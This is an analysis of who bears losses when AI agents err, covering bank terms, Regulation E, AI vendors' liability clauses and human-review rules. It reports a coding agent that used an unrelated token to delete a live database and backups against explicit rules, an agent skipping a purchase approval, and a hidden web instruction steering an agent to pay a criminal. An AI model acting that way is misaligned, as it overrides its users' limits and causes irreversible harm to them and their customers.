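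Section 4 of Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026) makes the customer "solely responsible" for all instructions from an outside agent acting on the customer's behalf. Citi will treat those instructions as authorized "even if they exceed or otherwise conflict with any prompts" the customer gave. It accepts no obligation to investigate whether the agent had authority or how far that authority went. Citi's public message was milder than the contract. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes the update as a caution.

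So if a customer tells an agent to pay a plumber $500 and it sends $5,000, the agreement treats the customer as having authorized the full $5,000. The clause applies only to third-party agents, not to Citi's own.

### When is a transfer unauthorized?

Federal law gives consumers some protection that a bank cannot remove in its terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what a consumer can lose through unauthorized electronic transfers. They apply to accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes. They generally do not apply to domestic wire transfers, which Citi's agreement also covers.

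Under the Act, a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. However, if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers do not count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. According to the official commentary on Regulation E, this holds even if the person exceeds the consumer's instructions. A father who gives his daughter a bank card to withdraw $100 bears the loss if she withdraws $500.

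It is unclear whether an AI agent with the customer's password is in the same position as the daughter. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organization, so a consumer could argue that the exception doesn't apply to software. But the main definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a "person other than the consumer" initiated it. If software made the transfer and no human or company was behind it, the transfer was never unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly about Comet, concluding that the agent was a tool and that its user was the one acting. The banking rules fall under a separate statute, so another court could disagree.

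To do better, the consumer needs to identify a person behind the software. The vendor is the obvious candidate because companies count as persons. If the consumer typed the bank password into the vendor's service, the bank will argue that the exception applies because the consumer gave the vendor access. The consumer has a better argument if the password never left their device, as Perplexity says of Comet, because the vendor's servers then directed the payment without receiving the means of access. A court would still have to accept that sending instructions amounts to initiating a transfer, and the Ninth Circuit declined to treat much the same activity as accessing Amazon's computers.

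The consumer must also have received no benefit. If an agent spends $5,000 on the wrong furniture, the consumer usually still gets the furniture, and if it moves $5,000 into the consumer's own savings account, the consumer still has the money. Either outcome would make a claim harder, even if a court accepted the consumer's reading of "person".

### Who bears a $5,000 loss?

Suppose $5,000 leaves a consumer's checking account by an ordinary electronic transfer and goes to a stranger who can't be found. Under the reading that favors the bank, the transfer was made by the customer or by someone the customer had given access to the account. Regulation E's limits on the customer's liability then don't apply, and the customer loses the full $5,000.

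Under the reading that favors the customer, the transfer was unauthorized. How much the customer owes then depends on whether someone stole the login and how soon the customer tells the bank.

| If the transfer was unauthorized and... | Customer pays | Bank pays |
|---|---|---|
| nobody lost or stole the login, and the customer reports the transfer within 60 days of the bank statement that shows it | Nothing | $5,000 |
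| someone stole the login, and the customer tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 | $4,950 |
| someone stole the login, the customer knew but waited longer than two business days, and the money left after that time | Up to $500 | At least $4,500 |

The $500 limit applies only if the bank shows that a prompt report would have prevented the later loss. If the customer does not report within the 60 days, there is no dollar limit on their liability for further transfers that a timely report would have stopped.

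If the agent simply misread a payee's name, the bank's interpretation is stronger. This is harsh, but the law already treats a careless or disobedient human helper the same way.

The consumer's reading is much stronger if a thief steals the bank password from the agent's vendor and uses it. The thief is a person, and the customer never gave the thief access. The official commentary counts a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. To charge the customer, the bank would have to treat the vendor's permission as the thief's, but the exception covers only the person to whom the customer gave access.

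In a third, harder kind of case, a criminal hides an instruction on a web page, and the agent reads it and sends the criminal $5,000. Nobody stole a password. The bank could compare this to a scam that tricks a consumer into making a payment, which Regulation E generally doesn't treat as unauthorized because the consumer initiated the transfer. The consumer would answer that the criminal was the only human who chose this payment. Courts will probably have to decide whether fooling a customer's software is more like fooling the customer or more like stealing the customer's card.

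### Can the banks' terms change the result?

The Act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it. Under the commentary, no agreement may make a consumer liable for more than Regulation E allows, and carelessness, such as writing a PIN on a bank card, does not raise the limits. A bank therefore cannot use an advance agreement with the customer to treat a theft as an authorized payment. Breaking the bank's rule against sharing a password should not raise the limits either.

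Citi's agreement partly allows for this. A general clause in section 2 makes the customer responsible for transfers issued in the customer's name, "whether or not authorized", but only to the extent the law permits. Section 4, on AI agents, does not repeat that qualification. Citi's refusal to investigate, also in section 4, would be legally doubtful if Citi applied it to complaints. When a consumer reports an unauthorized transfer in time, the Act requires the bank to investigate, normally within 10 business days, or longer if it provisionally returns the money. In a lawsuit, the bank also has to prove that the transfer was authorized.

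The terms change little where the law already puts the loss on the customer, as it probably does when an agent overspends. A court should refuse to enforce the terms where the law clearly puts the loss on the bank. They could most affect customers who never go to court. A customer who reads that they are "solely responsible" may not report a theft, and can lose their legal protection by delaying.

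The furnishing firm is in a weaker position because the Act does not protect business accounts. State law on funds transfers, in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, lets a bank treat even an unauthorized payment order as the customer's if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. Under Citi's agreement, the customer accepts that the bank's procedure is reasonable and is not meant to detect errors in an instruction. If the purchasing agent logged in correctly and wired $50,000 for the chairs, the firm would have little basis for holding the bank responsible. If a thief had taken the money, the firm might recover it, but only by proving that the thief did not get in through the firm's own people or systems. Having shared the password with an AI agent would make that hard to prove.

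### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

Banks argue that they cannot judge an agent they did not choose. If a customer asks an agent to pay $500 and the agent tells the bank to pay $5,000, the bank sees only a correct login and an instruction to pay $5,000. It has no contract with the agent's vendor, and if it refunds the customer, it may be unable to recover the money from anyone. If banks had to cover every such mistake, customers who never use agents would share the cost. Some customers might also blame an agent for a payment they had made themselves and regretted.

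These are good reasons to keep outside agents from moving money until they have their own logins and spending limits. They also support holding the customer responsible for an agent's ordinary mistakes, since the customer at least chose the agent and wrote its instructions. They are weaker reasons for charging customers when a criminal takes over the agent. Customers can't inspect a vendor's security, while a bank can hold back a large payment to a new payee or ask the customer to confirm it. A bank that never pays for such thefts has less reason to build those checks.

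The banks also have a commercial interest in blocking agents. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A customer who moved $20,000 from an account that pays nothing to one that pays 4% would earn $800 a year. JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving spare cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A bank that blocks competing agents and offers its own can decide how thoroughly its agent searches for better rates elsewhere.

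The banks' worry about deposits is partly a public concern, because banks use deposits to make loans, and software that moved many customers' money on the same day could leave a bank short of cash. That may be a reason to limit how fast agents can move money, but it doesn't justify making a customer pay for a theft. Citi's distinction between its own agent and everyone else's is easier to defend, because a bank can test and control software that it runs. The distinction becomes a competition problem if outside vendors cannot qualify for the same treatment by meeting a published security standard.

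Regulators have started to examine whether lenders are unfairly trying to hold customers liable for losses caused by AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining the same question. Unfair-terms law could matter even where the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not decide who pays. A regulator could let banks keep terms that hold customers to an agent's ordinary mistakes, but require the same clause to state that the limits of $50 and $500 still apply when someone steals the login.

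## How do vendors' contracts assign responsibility for what an agent does?

Vendors' contracts generally make the customer responsible for what an AI agent does and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. Many vendors also promise to cover lawsuits against the customer, but usually only those over intellectual property, such as copyright. That promise would not help a firm that has to pay for 900 unwanted chairs its agent ordered.

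Under these contracts and the banks' new terms, a customer whose agent makes a wrong payment could get no money back from either the vendor or the bank, unless federal law makes the bank pay. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require the user to raise the error promptly with the bank or payment provider, but Citi's terms treat whatever an outside agent does as the customer's own act.

### Making the agent's acts the customer's own

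OpenAI's rules for agents make the user responsible for the actions an agent takes and the content it shares. The user also decides what access, authority and instructions to give it. The rules are in a section called "Dots and Agentic Features", Dots being OpenAI's autonomous agents. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, dates the clauses to September 30, 2026.

Describing an agent as a feature helps the vendor because a company that sells access to software mainly owes its customers working software. A company that buys things for its customers may be their legal agent and owe them loyalty and care. But OpenAI's clause also refers to actions that agents take "on your behalf", which is close to how the Restatement describes a legal agent's work. A customer could quote that phrase to argue that the vendor was its legal agent. Stern and Greenwood found that some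 vendors' terms of service declare an agency relationship.

Anthropic has separate terms for consumers and businesses. The American version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) defines "Actions" as things the software does for the user in other systems, and makes the user responsible for all of them. Its *Commercial Terms of Service*, in force since June 17, 2025 according to ConductAtlas, have no separate rule for actions. They make the customer responsible for "all activity under its account", wording that software companies used long before AI agents to cover cases such as employees sharing a password.

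A contract's wording can limit which of an agent's actions bind the customer. ConductAtlas' *AI Functionality User Responsibility and Legal Binding* quotes the terms of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications. Customers agree to be "legally bound" by what Vercel's AI features do for them "in accordance with your settings". If a customer's settings capped orders at 200 chairs and the software ordered 1,000, the customer could argue that it never agreed to be bound by that order. Vercel's clause on outside agents that the customer connects does not include the words about settings, and it also makes the customer pay for any Vercel services those agents use.

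Users of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask can also use agents that MetaMask did not supply. Unlike a bank, MetaMask does not hold its users' money. According to ConductAtlas' *User Responsibility for AI Agent Actions*, a user who gives an agent their wallet credentials remains "fully responsible" for everything the agent does with them. The user must also monitor the agent's permissions and revoke them when necessary.

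If something goes wrong, the vendor can use duties like this one to argue that the customer broke the contract. OpenAI requires users to set "appropriate limits" on their agents, so a firm that set no limit on its purchasing agent's total spending may have broken its contract.

These clauses bind only the parties who agreed to them. The furniture seller never agreed to them, so they cannot determine whether the firm owes it $50,000. They also cannot stop a stranger harmed by the agent from suing the vendor.

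### What the vendor promises

In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement for businesses, OpenAI warrants that the services will work in all material respects as their documentation describes. Otherwise, it provides them "as is" and does not promise that outputs will be accurate. In its business terms, Anthropic warrants only that it is entitled to sign the contract, and disclaims any promise that the service is accurate or free of errors.

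A warranty based on documentation is more useful for an agent than for a chatbot. Vendors describe an agent's safeguards, such as a pause for approval before each purchase, but few would write that their model never misreads a number. OpenAI's Operator skipped such a pause when it bought the $31 eggs. A business whose agent skipped a documented step could claim a breach of warranty without proving that the model should have been more accurate.

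The vendors' indemnities come from an earlier dispute over copyright in AI outputs. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in covering copyright claims. These promises now extend to some agent products, including Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud's platform for employees' AI agents, which is on the company's list of covered services. But a copyright indemnity would not cover a claim by the supplier whose database the purchasing agent broke into, or by the rival furniture maker that the agent's email defamed.

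Even for copyright, the promise may be weaker than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude claims that arise from combining their output with other companies' products. An agent does much of its work in other companies' systems, so a vendor could try to apply that exclusion often.

The customer also indemnifies the vendor, and this indemnity can be broader than the vendor's. Under OpenAI's business agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to "Customer Content", which includes both the customer's prompts and the model's outputs. If the rival furniture maker sued OpenAI over the false email about collapsing chairs, the firm would probably have to pay for OpenAI's defense and any damages. Anthropic's customer indemnity is narrower. It covers claims about the customer's inputs and prohibited uses, so the firm would probably owe nothing for a falsehood that the model made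 up on its own.

Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolated containers, goes further than either. According to PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, Docker's terms disclaim liability for an AI agent's actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The customer must also defend Docker against third parties who sue over those actions. PromptArmor sells alerts about such clauses, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but this one would worry most buyers anyway. Google made a more modest change in October 2026, when it extended its list of forbidden uses and the customer's indemnity to cover AI agents, according to ConductAtlas.

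### The cap

OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability to business customers at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. ConductAtlas reports the same cap in its summary of OpenAI's current business terms. Both also exclude liability for indirect losses, including lost profits, and Anthropic expressly excludes lost data.

The caps also limit the customer's liability, but they are less even-handed than they look because neither company's cap covers indemnities. If a court awarded the rival furniture maker $200,000 against OpenAI, the firm could owe OpenAI the whole amount. OpenAI would still owe the firm no more than a year's fees for the mistaken chair order.

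The liability caps for consumers are slightly different. Anthropic's American terms cap liability at six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, and OpenAI's consumer terms use 12 months' payments or $100, according to ConductAtlas. For developers who build on Google's Gemini models, ConductAtlas quotes a cap of 12 months' payments, though Google may instead supply the service again. That remedy would do little for a firm whose agent had bought 1,000 unwanted chairs.

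Customers get the least protection for products in beta or preview. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* provide no indemnity for beta services and cap its liability at $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less. Google Cloud also provides no indemnity for preview products, and caps its liability for them at $25,000 or the main contract's limit, whichever is less. Some agents are preview products. For example, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* classify Google's research agent Co-Scientist as both an "AI Agent" and a preview product.

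Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant follow the general pattern. Users are responsible for how they use its outputs, and Microsoft does not guarantee that those outputs are accurate, according to Barry's *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*.

| Vendor and date of terms | What the customer takes on | Most the vendor may owe, apart from intellectual property claims |
|---|---|---|
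| OpenAI, business (November 2026; cap from May 2025) | The agent's actions, messages and purchases | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, business (June 2025) | All activity under its account | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic, US consumers (October 2025) | All actions the software takes for the user | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Google Cloud (October 2026; preview cap July 2026) | Third-party claims over breaches involving AI agents | For preview products, $25,000 or less |
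| Microsoft Copilot (undated, from Barry) | How it uses the outputs | Typically 12 months' fees |
| Docker (undated, from PromptArmor) | Third-party claims over an agent's actions | Nothing for an agent's actions |
| Vercel (July 2026 copy, from ConductAtlas) | Being legally bound by the agent's actions | Nothing for an agent's actions |
| MetaMask (July 2026 copy, from ConductAtlas) | Everything an agent does with the user's credentials | Nothing for losses the user's agent causes |

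### Why vendors write terms like these

Much of this language is older than AI agents. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that AI vendors took the structure from contracts for ordinary business software, where customers have accepted caps and disclaimers for decades.

Vendors can also reasonably argue that if they had to cover every customer's worst mistake, they would have to charge all customers more, including those who make only small purchases. A company that charges $1,000 a year for an agent doesn't know whether a customer will use it to buy pencils or aircraft parts, which the customer does know. The customer also chooses the agent's permissions and spending limit.

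Customers can argue that some mistakes are beyond their control. The furnishing firm can cap its agent's spending, but it cannot retrain the model to read quantities correctly. Mark Khater, who heads a strategy center at the University of Cambridge, similarly argues in Barry's article that the usual disclaimer is based on the assumption that a tool's operator controls its output, which doesn't fit an agent that takes a series of steps without review. Vendors' marketing also conflicts with that assumption. Salesforce, for example, has promoted its agents as digital labor, and a business that hires labor expects more than access to a feature.

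A fairer contract would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The customer would bear losses that its own settings could have prevented, and the vendor would bear losses caused by product defects. Splunk, a data analysis company, has terms that come closest to this. As PromptArmor reads them, Splunk accepts liability for defects in its AI features, while the customer is responsible for misuse, bad configuration and missing oversight. The vendor and the firm would still dispute the chair order under such terms, because the agent misread the number and the firm had set no limit on the total.

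### What large buyers can ask for

Khater recommends that business buyers negotiate three additions to the standard contract. Each would help the furnishing firm in a different way.

- **An accuracy warranty for the particular use.** The vendor might promise that the agent will order the right quantity 99.9% of the time. But if the firm places 2,000 orders a year, the vendor could keep that promise and still get two wrong, and one of those could be the order for 1,000 chairs.
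- **A partial indemnity for losses from serious inaccuracies.** This would help the firm more, because it pays for a single expensive mistake even if the agent is usually right.
- **A duty to disclose known problems**, both at the start and as new ones emerge. If the vendor knew that its agent sometimes added zeros, the firm could have set a tighter limit, or could later use the vendor's silence against it.

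Khater thinks large banks have enough bargaining power to get all three, but Barry reports that most are not using it. Kevin Williams, who runs the consultancy Ascend AI Labs, has seen companies give AI tools to hundreds of employees with little care. These are the impressions of people who advise on AI or sell software, and Barry gives no figures for how often buyers ask for better terms or get them.

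The experts also disagree about what will change the standard terms. Khater expects insurers to force the change by refusing to cover customers whose vendors won't share the risk. Williams expects the first major court verdict to have more effect. A verdict could take a while, because OpenAI and Anthropic both send disputes with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private and sets no precedent. It is more likely to come from a lawsuit by a third party who never signed the contract.

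### Who would pay for a deleted database?

An incident in April 2026 involved several contracts at once. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. In a file that had nothing to do with the task, it found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider, and with that token it deleted the storage volume holding the live customer database. The backups were stored so close to the database that they were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm it.

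Brinsa writes that the agent broke the explicit safety rules PocketOS had given it when it deleted live data. But it never exceeded its access, because its token allowed the deletion.

Standard clauses like those above would divide the losses as follows. Individually negotiated contracts could change any of these results.

| Loss | Contract that governs it | Likely result on standard terms |
|---|---|---|
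| Lost data and the cost of rebuilding it | PocketOS and Cursor | Excluded as lost data, or capped at a year's fees |
| The same loss, if PocketOS blames the cloud provider for deleting without confirmation | PocketOS and the cloud provider | PocketOS is responsible, because the agent used its token |
| PocketOS's lost income | Both of these contracts | Excluded as lost profits |
| Losses of the car rental companies | PocketOS and each rental company | PocketOS pays, up to any cap in its own contract |

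The table omits Anthropic because a company that uses Claude through Cursor normally has its contract with Cursor. To sue Anthropic, PocketOS would need a claim outside contract, such as negligence. The vendors' indemnities would not cover the rental companies' claims, because those claims would be about missing bookings and the indemnities are for copyright claims.

Wording like Vercel's might have given PocketOS an argument against the agent's vendor, because PocketOS's safety rules were arguably part of its settings and the agent did not follow them. The same argument would be much weaker against the cloud provider, which saw only a valid token. PocketOS could instead argue that a platform should not let anyone delete a company's data and backups in one step. That is a sensible criticism of the design, but whether the design breached the contract depends on what the provider had promised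 about backups and confirmations.

### The chair order against the vendor

Suppose the furnishing firm has paid its vendor $1,000 in fees over the past year. The furniture seller holds the firm to the whole order and won't take any chairs back, so the firm resells the extra 900 for $30 each. It loses $20 a chair, or $18,000 in total.

The firm must first show that the vendor breached the contract. It would struggle to do so under terms like Anthropic's, because the vendor promised nothing about performance. It could succeed under terms like OpenAI's if the documentation described a safeguard that failed. If the agent simply misread "100", the vendor would rely on its refusal to guarantee accuracy.

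The vendor would then argue that the $18,000 is an indirect loss, which the contract excludes altogether. On this view, the direct loss is only the value of a month or so of faulty service, and the chairs are a further consequence. The firm has a good reply, because the whole purpose of a purchasing agent is to buy things, and a wrong purchase is the most direct result its failure could have. But even if the firm wins this argument, the cap limits its recovery to $1,000, and it bears the other $17,000.

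A new customer that had used the agent for two months at the same price would have an even lower cap, about $167, when its settings were least tested. Negotiating a higher multiple of the fees would not solve the problem, since ten times the annual fee would still leave the first firm $8,000 short. The fees have little to do with how much an agent can spend, so a cap tied to the agent's spending limit would match the risk better. It would also give both sides a reason to set that limit carefully.

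OpenAI's agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence, which in American law means roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. One misread number would not qualify, but the firm would have a better case if the vendor's own tests had shown the agent adding zeros to orders and the vendor had kept selling it without a warning. Khater expects the serious litigation to be about what the vendor knew of its system's limitations and when.

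### When the law overrides the contract

California law governs Anthropic's business terms for customers outside Europe. A California court can refuse to enforce a term that is unconscionable, meaning that both the way the contract was made and the term itself were unfair. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that disclaimers which put all the responsibility on users might be unconscionable. A consumer who clicked "I agree" has a much better chance of winning on this argument than a business does. The furnishing firm could argue that it had no real choice because the big vendors all offer similar terms, but courts have long enforced similar liability caps between companies.

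Section 1668 of California's Civil Code also prohibits contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. In 2025 the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that the statute also invalidates caps on damages for willful injury. But the court left companies free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract, and a misread number is likely to be only an ordinary breach.

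The Future of Privacy Forum adds that a contract cannot remove a consumer's right under UETA to undo certain errors, but that right probably doesn't cover mistakes by the consumer's own agent.

European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's Directive 93/13/EEC, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. ConductAtlas suggests that both laws could limit clauses that require consumers to give broad indemnities.

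Their effect is visible in Anthropic's documents. The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* still caps the company's liability at six months' payments or €100, whichever is greater. But the cap does not apply to death or injury caused by the company's negligence, to fraud, or to anything else that the law does not allow it to limit, including the consumer's right to a service that is fit for purpose and as described. The American version makes the user indemnify Anthropic for almost any claim connected with using the service. The liability section of the European version contains no indemnity from the user, although its heading still includes the word "indemnity".

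So a European consumer whose agent ordered ten times too many chairs might recover more than €100. The consumer would have to show that software that misreads a plain number is not fit for purpose, and that the loss was foreseeable. Foreseeability should be easier to show. MetaMask changed its terms in July 2026 to confirm that they do not override the rights of UK and EU consumers. Vendors also cannot use their terms to avoid the EU's product liability rules when a defective agent injures someone.

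Businesses get less protection than consumers. The EU directive covers only consumers, although some countries, notably Germany, also review standard terms between companies. In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions of liability in a company's standard terms to be reasonable, and a court may consider each side's bargaining power and ability to insure. In England, a contract cannot waive liability for fraud, but a clause between businesses that excludes liability for gross negligence normally has to pass the same reasonableness test as other exclusions. Barry reports that no contract on either side of the Atlantic can waive liability for either, which is too broad for gross negligence in England.

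A British firm may not be able to rely on the 1977 Act. Anthropic's business terms put contracts with British customers under Irish law and send disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. The Act applies to a contract under foreign law only in limited cases, such as when one side chose that law mainly to avoid the Act.

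## When do vendors' contracts require human review or forbid relying on AI alone?

Vendors mostly require human review when AI output could decide something important about a particular person, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a medical treatment. The order for 1,000 chairs falls outside most of these rules, although OpenAI's latest wording might cover it. The rules are usually in the vendor's usage policy, so a customer who skips a required review breaches the contract even where no law requires one.

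### How strict are the clauses?

OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use*, a guide for ChatGPT users, recommends human involvement in important work but does not require it. Microsoft warns that it does not guarantee Copilot's outputs are suitable for making decisions, according to Barry. Replit, which sells a platform for writing software, makes users "solely responsible for evaluating" AI output before they use it, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Actions and User Responsibility*. The clause puts the blame for a bad output on the user but doesn't clearly forbid using an unchecked one.

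OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbid certain uses without human review, but neither specifies who must do the review. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) requires the reviewer to be qualified in the field. The *AI Agent Terms of Use* (2025) of Uphold, a financial platform, forbid relying on the AI alone, although Uphold's "agent" only answers questions. The strictest clauses ban a use no matter who reviews the output, as does one in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, which apply to developers who build on Google's models.

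| Strength | Whose text, and its date | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to check | OpenAI, ChatGPT guide (undated) | "Keep a human in the loop for important work" |
| Duty to review | OpenAI (November 20, 2026) | No high-stakes actions "without human review" |
| Duty to review | Google (December 17, 2024) | No harmful automated decisions "without human supervision" |
| Duty to involve a qualified person | Anthropic (November 12, 2026) | "A qualified person must meaningfully review" |
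| Sole-reliance ban | Uphold (September 3, 2025) | Not "a sole or authoritative source" |
| Outright ban | Google, Gemini API (2025 copy) | No use "in clinical practice" |

A ban on relying solely on a chatbot's answer can be easier to satisfy than a duty to have a person review it. An investor who checks Uphold's answer against a second chatbot has not relied solely on Uphold's, even if nobody who understands investing has reviewed either answer.

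A customer can't avoid a model maker's policy by buying the model from a cloud company. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that Anthropic's rules also bind businesses that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud.

OpenAI used to be stricter. In December 2024, the company prohibited high-risk automated decisions entirely, while Google allowed them under human supervision, according to Best of AI's *Google says customers can use its AI in 'high-risk' domains* (2024), a summary of a TechCrunch report. By July 2025, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited automated decisions in sensitive areas only when no human was involved.

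### Did OpenAI ban legal and medical answers?

OpenAI's revised usage policies, published on October 29, 2025, prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Several outlets misread the revision. Rahimi's *OpenAI Curbs Chatgpt's Role as a Consultant* stated in its headline that OpenAI "bans" medical, legal and tailored financial advice. remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy* told readers that ChatGPT would now refuse to analyze X-rays or supply templates for lawsuits.

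The outlets had mistaken a rule about what customers may do for a change in what the model will answer. Particle.news' *OpenAI Clarifies ChatGPT Rules* reports that OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT would still offer general information about health, law and finance. A blog post, Alpha Efficiency's *ChatGPT’s Policy Update Handed Lawyers a 100% Credibility Advantage*, reports that ChatGPT still drafted purchase agreements and explained negligence law when tested after the revision.

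OpenAI's rule requiring human review of high-stakes decisions predates the October revision. A copy of its *Usage policies* (2025) printed on October 3 already contains the rule, though FindLaw presented it as a result of the October change.

The clause on licensed advice, though, did not make clear whether a tenant who asked ChatGPT about signing a lease was receiving advice or using the service to provide it. The November 2026 version removes most of the doubt, because it applies only to people "building or offering AI tools" that give tailored advice to others. The tenant can therefore ask, but a start-up that sells lease advice with no lawyer involved is in breach. OpenAI also prohibits anyone from implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

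Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes the 2025 clause as a way for OpenAI to shift liability to its users. That explains the clause better than reading it as a ban on legal advice, since the model kept answering legal questions.

### Who must review, and for whom?

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most detailed of these texts, and it applies the same duties to advice and decisions in every field. A qualified person with authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it before it reaches an individual who might rely on it or anyone uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, and a license if the law requires one for the work, and remains responsible for the result. The customer must also tell the individual that AI helped produce the advice or decision, but need not name Claude.

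According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), these duties covered only consumer-facing outputs, not dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy has no such limit. The duties now depend on whether the output advises or decides about an individual.

Suppose a software company sells employers an agent, built on Claude, that ranks job applicants. Under the 2025 explanation, the company could argue that it dealt only with other businesses. The 2026 policy lists screening, ranking and rejecting candidates, so a qualified person must review the results even though the applicants never see them. For this company the change would be more than a clarification, although Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications and Cornelißen also reports that the duties are the same as before.

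*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new policy replaces seven broad high-risk categories with 11 specific areas and no longer treats automatically generated content for publication as high-risk.

### Legal advice

Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review advice to an individual about their rights, obligations or liability, and any document that the individual will sign or file. The policy doesn't require review of general explanations of what a law says or drafts that stay inside a law office. A lawyer therefore doesn't have to review Claude's internal case summaries, but must review a letter that tells the client what to do.

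The policy is less clear about people who use Claude for their own legal problems. The duties apply when a user "provides" a recommendation, which suggests advice to somebody else. But read literally, the policy would require a tenant to find a lawyer before reading Claude's opinion of the lease, and Anthropic has not written an exception for personal use, whereas OpenAI in effect has. Anthropic probably does not intend the literal reading, because it would make asking its own app an ordinary question a breach.

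OpenAI's rule on licensed advice would apply to the start-up selling lease advice. A second rule requires human review of high-stakes legal steps, which now expressly include "submissions", so it could cover an agent that files a court document on its own. OpenAI's policy bans deceit but does not specifically require telling the client about the AI. Google lists law among its high-risk domains and prohibits users from presenting AI content as purely human work in order to deceive.

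Anthropic allows people to use Claude to recommend the outcome of a civil dispute if someone qualified reviews the recommendation. It bans the same use in criminal justice, including for decisions to arrest, charge or sentence, even with human review.

### Medical advice and treatment

Google has the strictest medical clause. Its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* from May 2024 forbid developers to use the API in clinical practice, to provide medical advice, or for any purpose that needs approval from a medical device regulator. Google's general usage policy, however, lists healthcare among the fields where automated decisions are acceptable under human supervision. Because the API terms incorporate that policy, developers must comply with both, so a doctor's supervision doesn't lift the ban.

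Anthropic allows medical uses if a qualified person checks any diagnosis, change of dose or interpretation of test results before the patient receives it. A hospital that has Claude summarize records for a doctor probably needs no extra review under Anthropic's rules, because the summary is an internal document, not the final recommendation. The same tool built on the Gemini API might well count as use in clinical practice.

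Anthropic's review requirement also covers decisions about access to care, such as a patient's place on a waiting list. As an exception, an insurer's agent may approve treatment that a clinician has ordered without a person reviewing the approval first, if the law allows this. But if the agent approves only six of the ten physiotherapy sessions ordered, a person must review the decision, because a partial approval isn't wholly favorable to the patient. The exception is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it doesn't help catch payments that the insurer should have refused.

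### Money

Anthropic requires human review of personalized recommendations to buy or sell particular investments, advice on an individual's taxes, and decisions on credit and insurance. It exempts some favorable decisions from review, but not loan approvals.

But Anthropic's list does not include making payments. The policy also excludes from its human-review rule carrying out a decision a person has already made and business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. An agent built on Claude could order $50,000 worth of chairs without breaching the rule.

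OpenAI's new wording is broader. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the rule covered "high-stakes decisions". Since November 20, 2026, it has covered actions, including transactions and "other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety" or other important interests, and the list of sensitive areas includes financial activities. The furnishing firm could argue that "person" means a human here and that the order only cost a company money. OpenAI could reply that its contracts often treat companies as persons, and that $50,000 is a serious amount for a small firm. The firm's reading is better, though far from certain, because the rule is in a section about people's ability to make decisions about their lives.

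OpenAI went further for investments in its July 2025 guidance for ChatGPT agent, telling users not to automate stock trading, with no exception for trades that a human approves. Uphold's much weaker terms let investors act on the chatbot's answer at their own risk.

### Machines and other safety-critical systems

Anthropic has separate rules for hardware that acts on Claude's output without human approval and could hurt someone, because approving every action isn't practical when, for example, an agent drives a forklift. The rules cover hardware such as vehicles in places where people may be present, machinery that can crush, devices that give drugs, and systems that run industrial processes.

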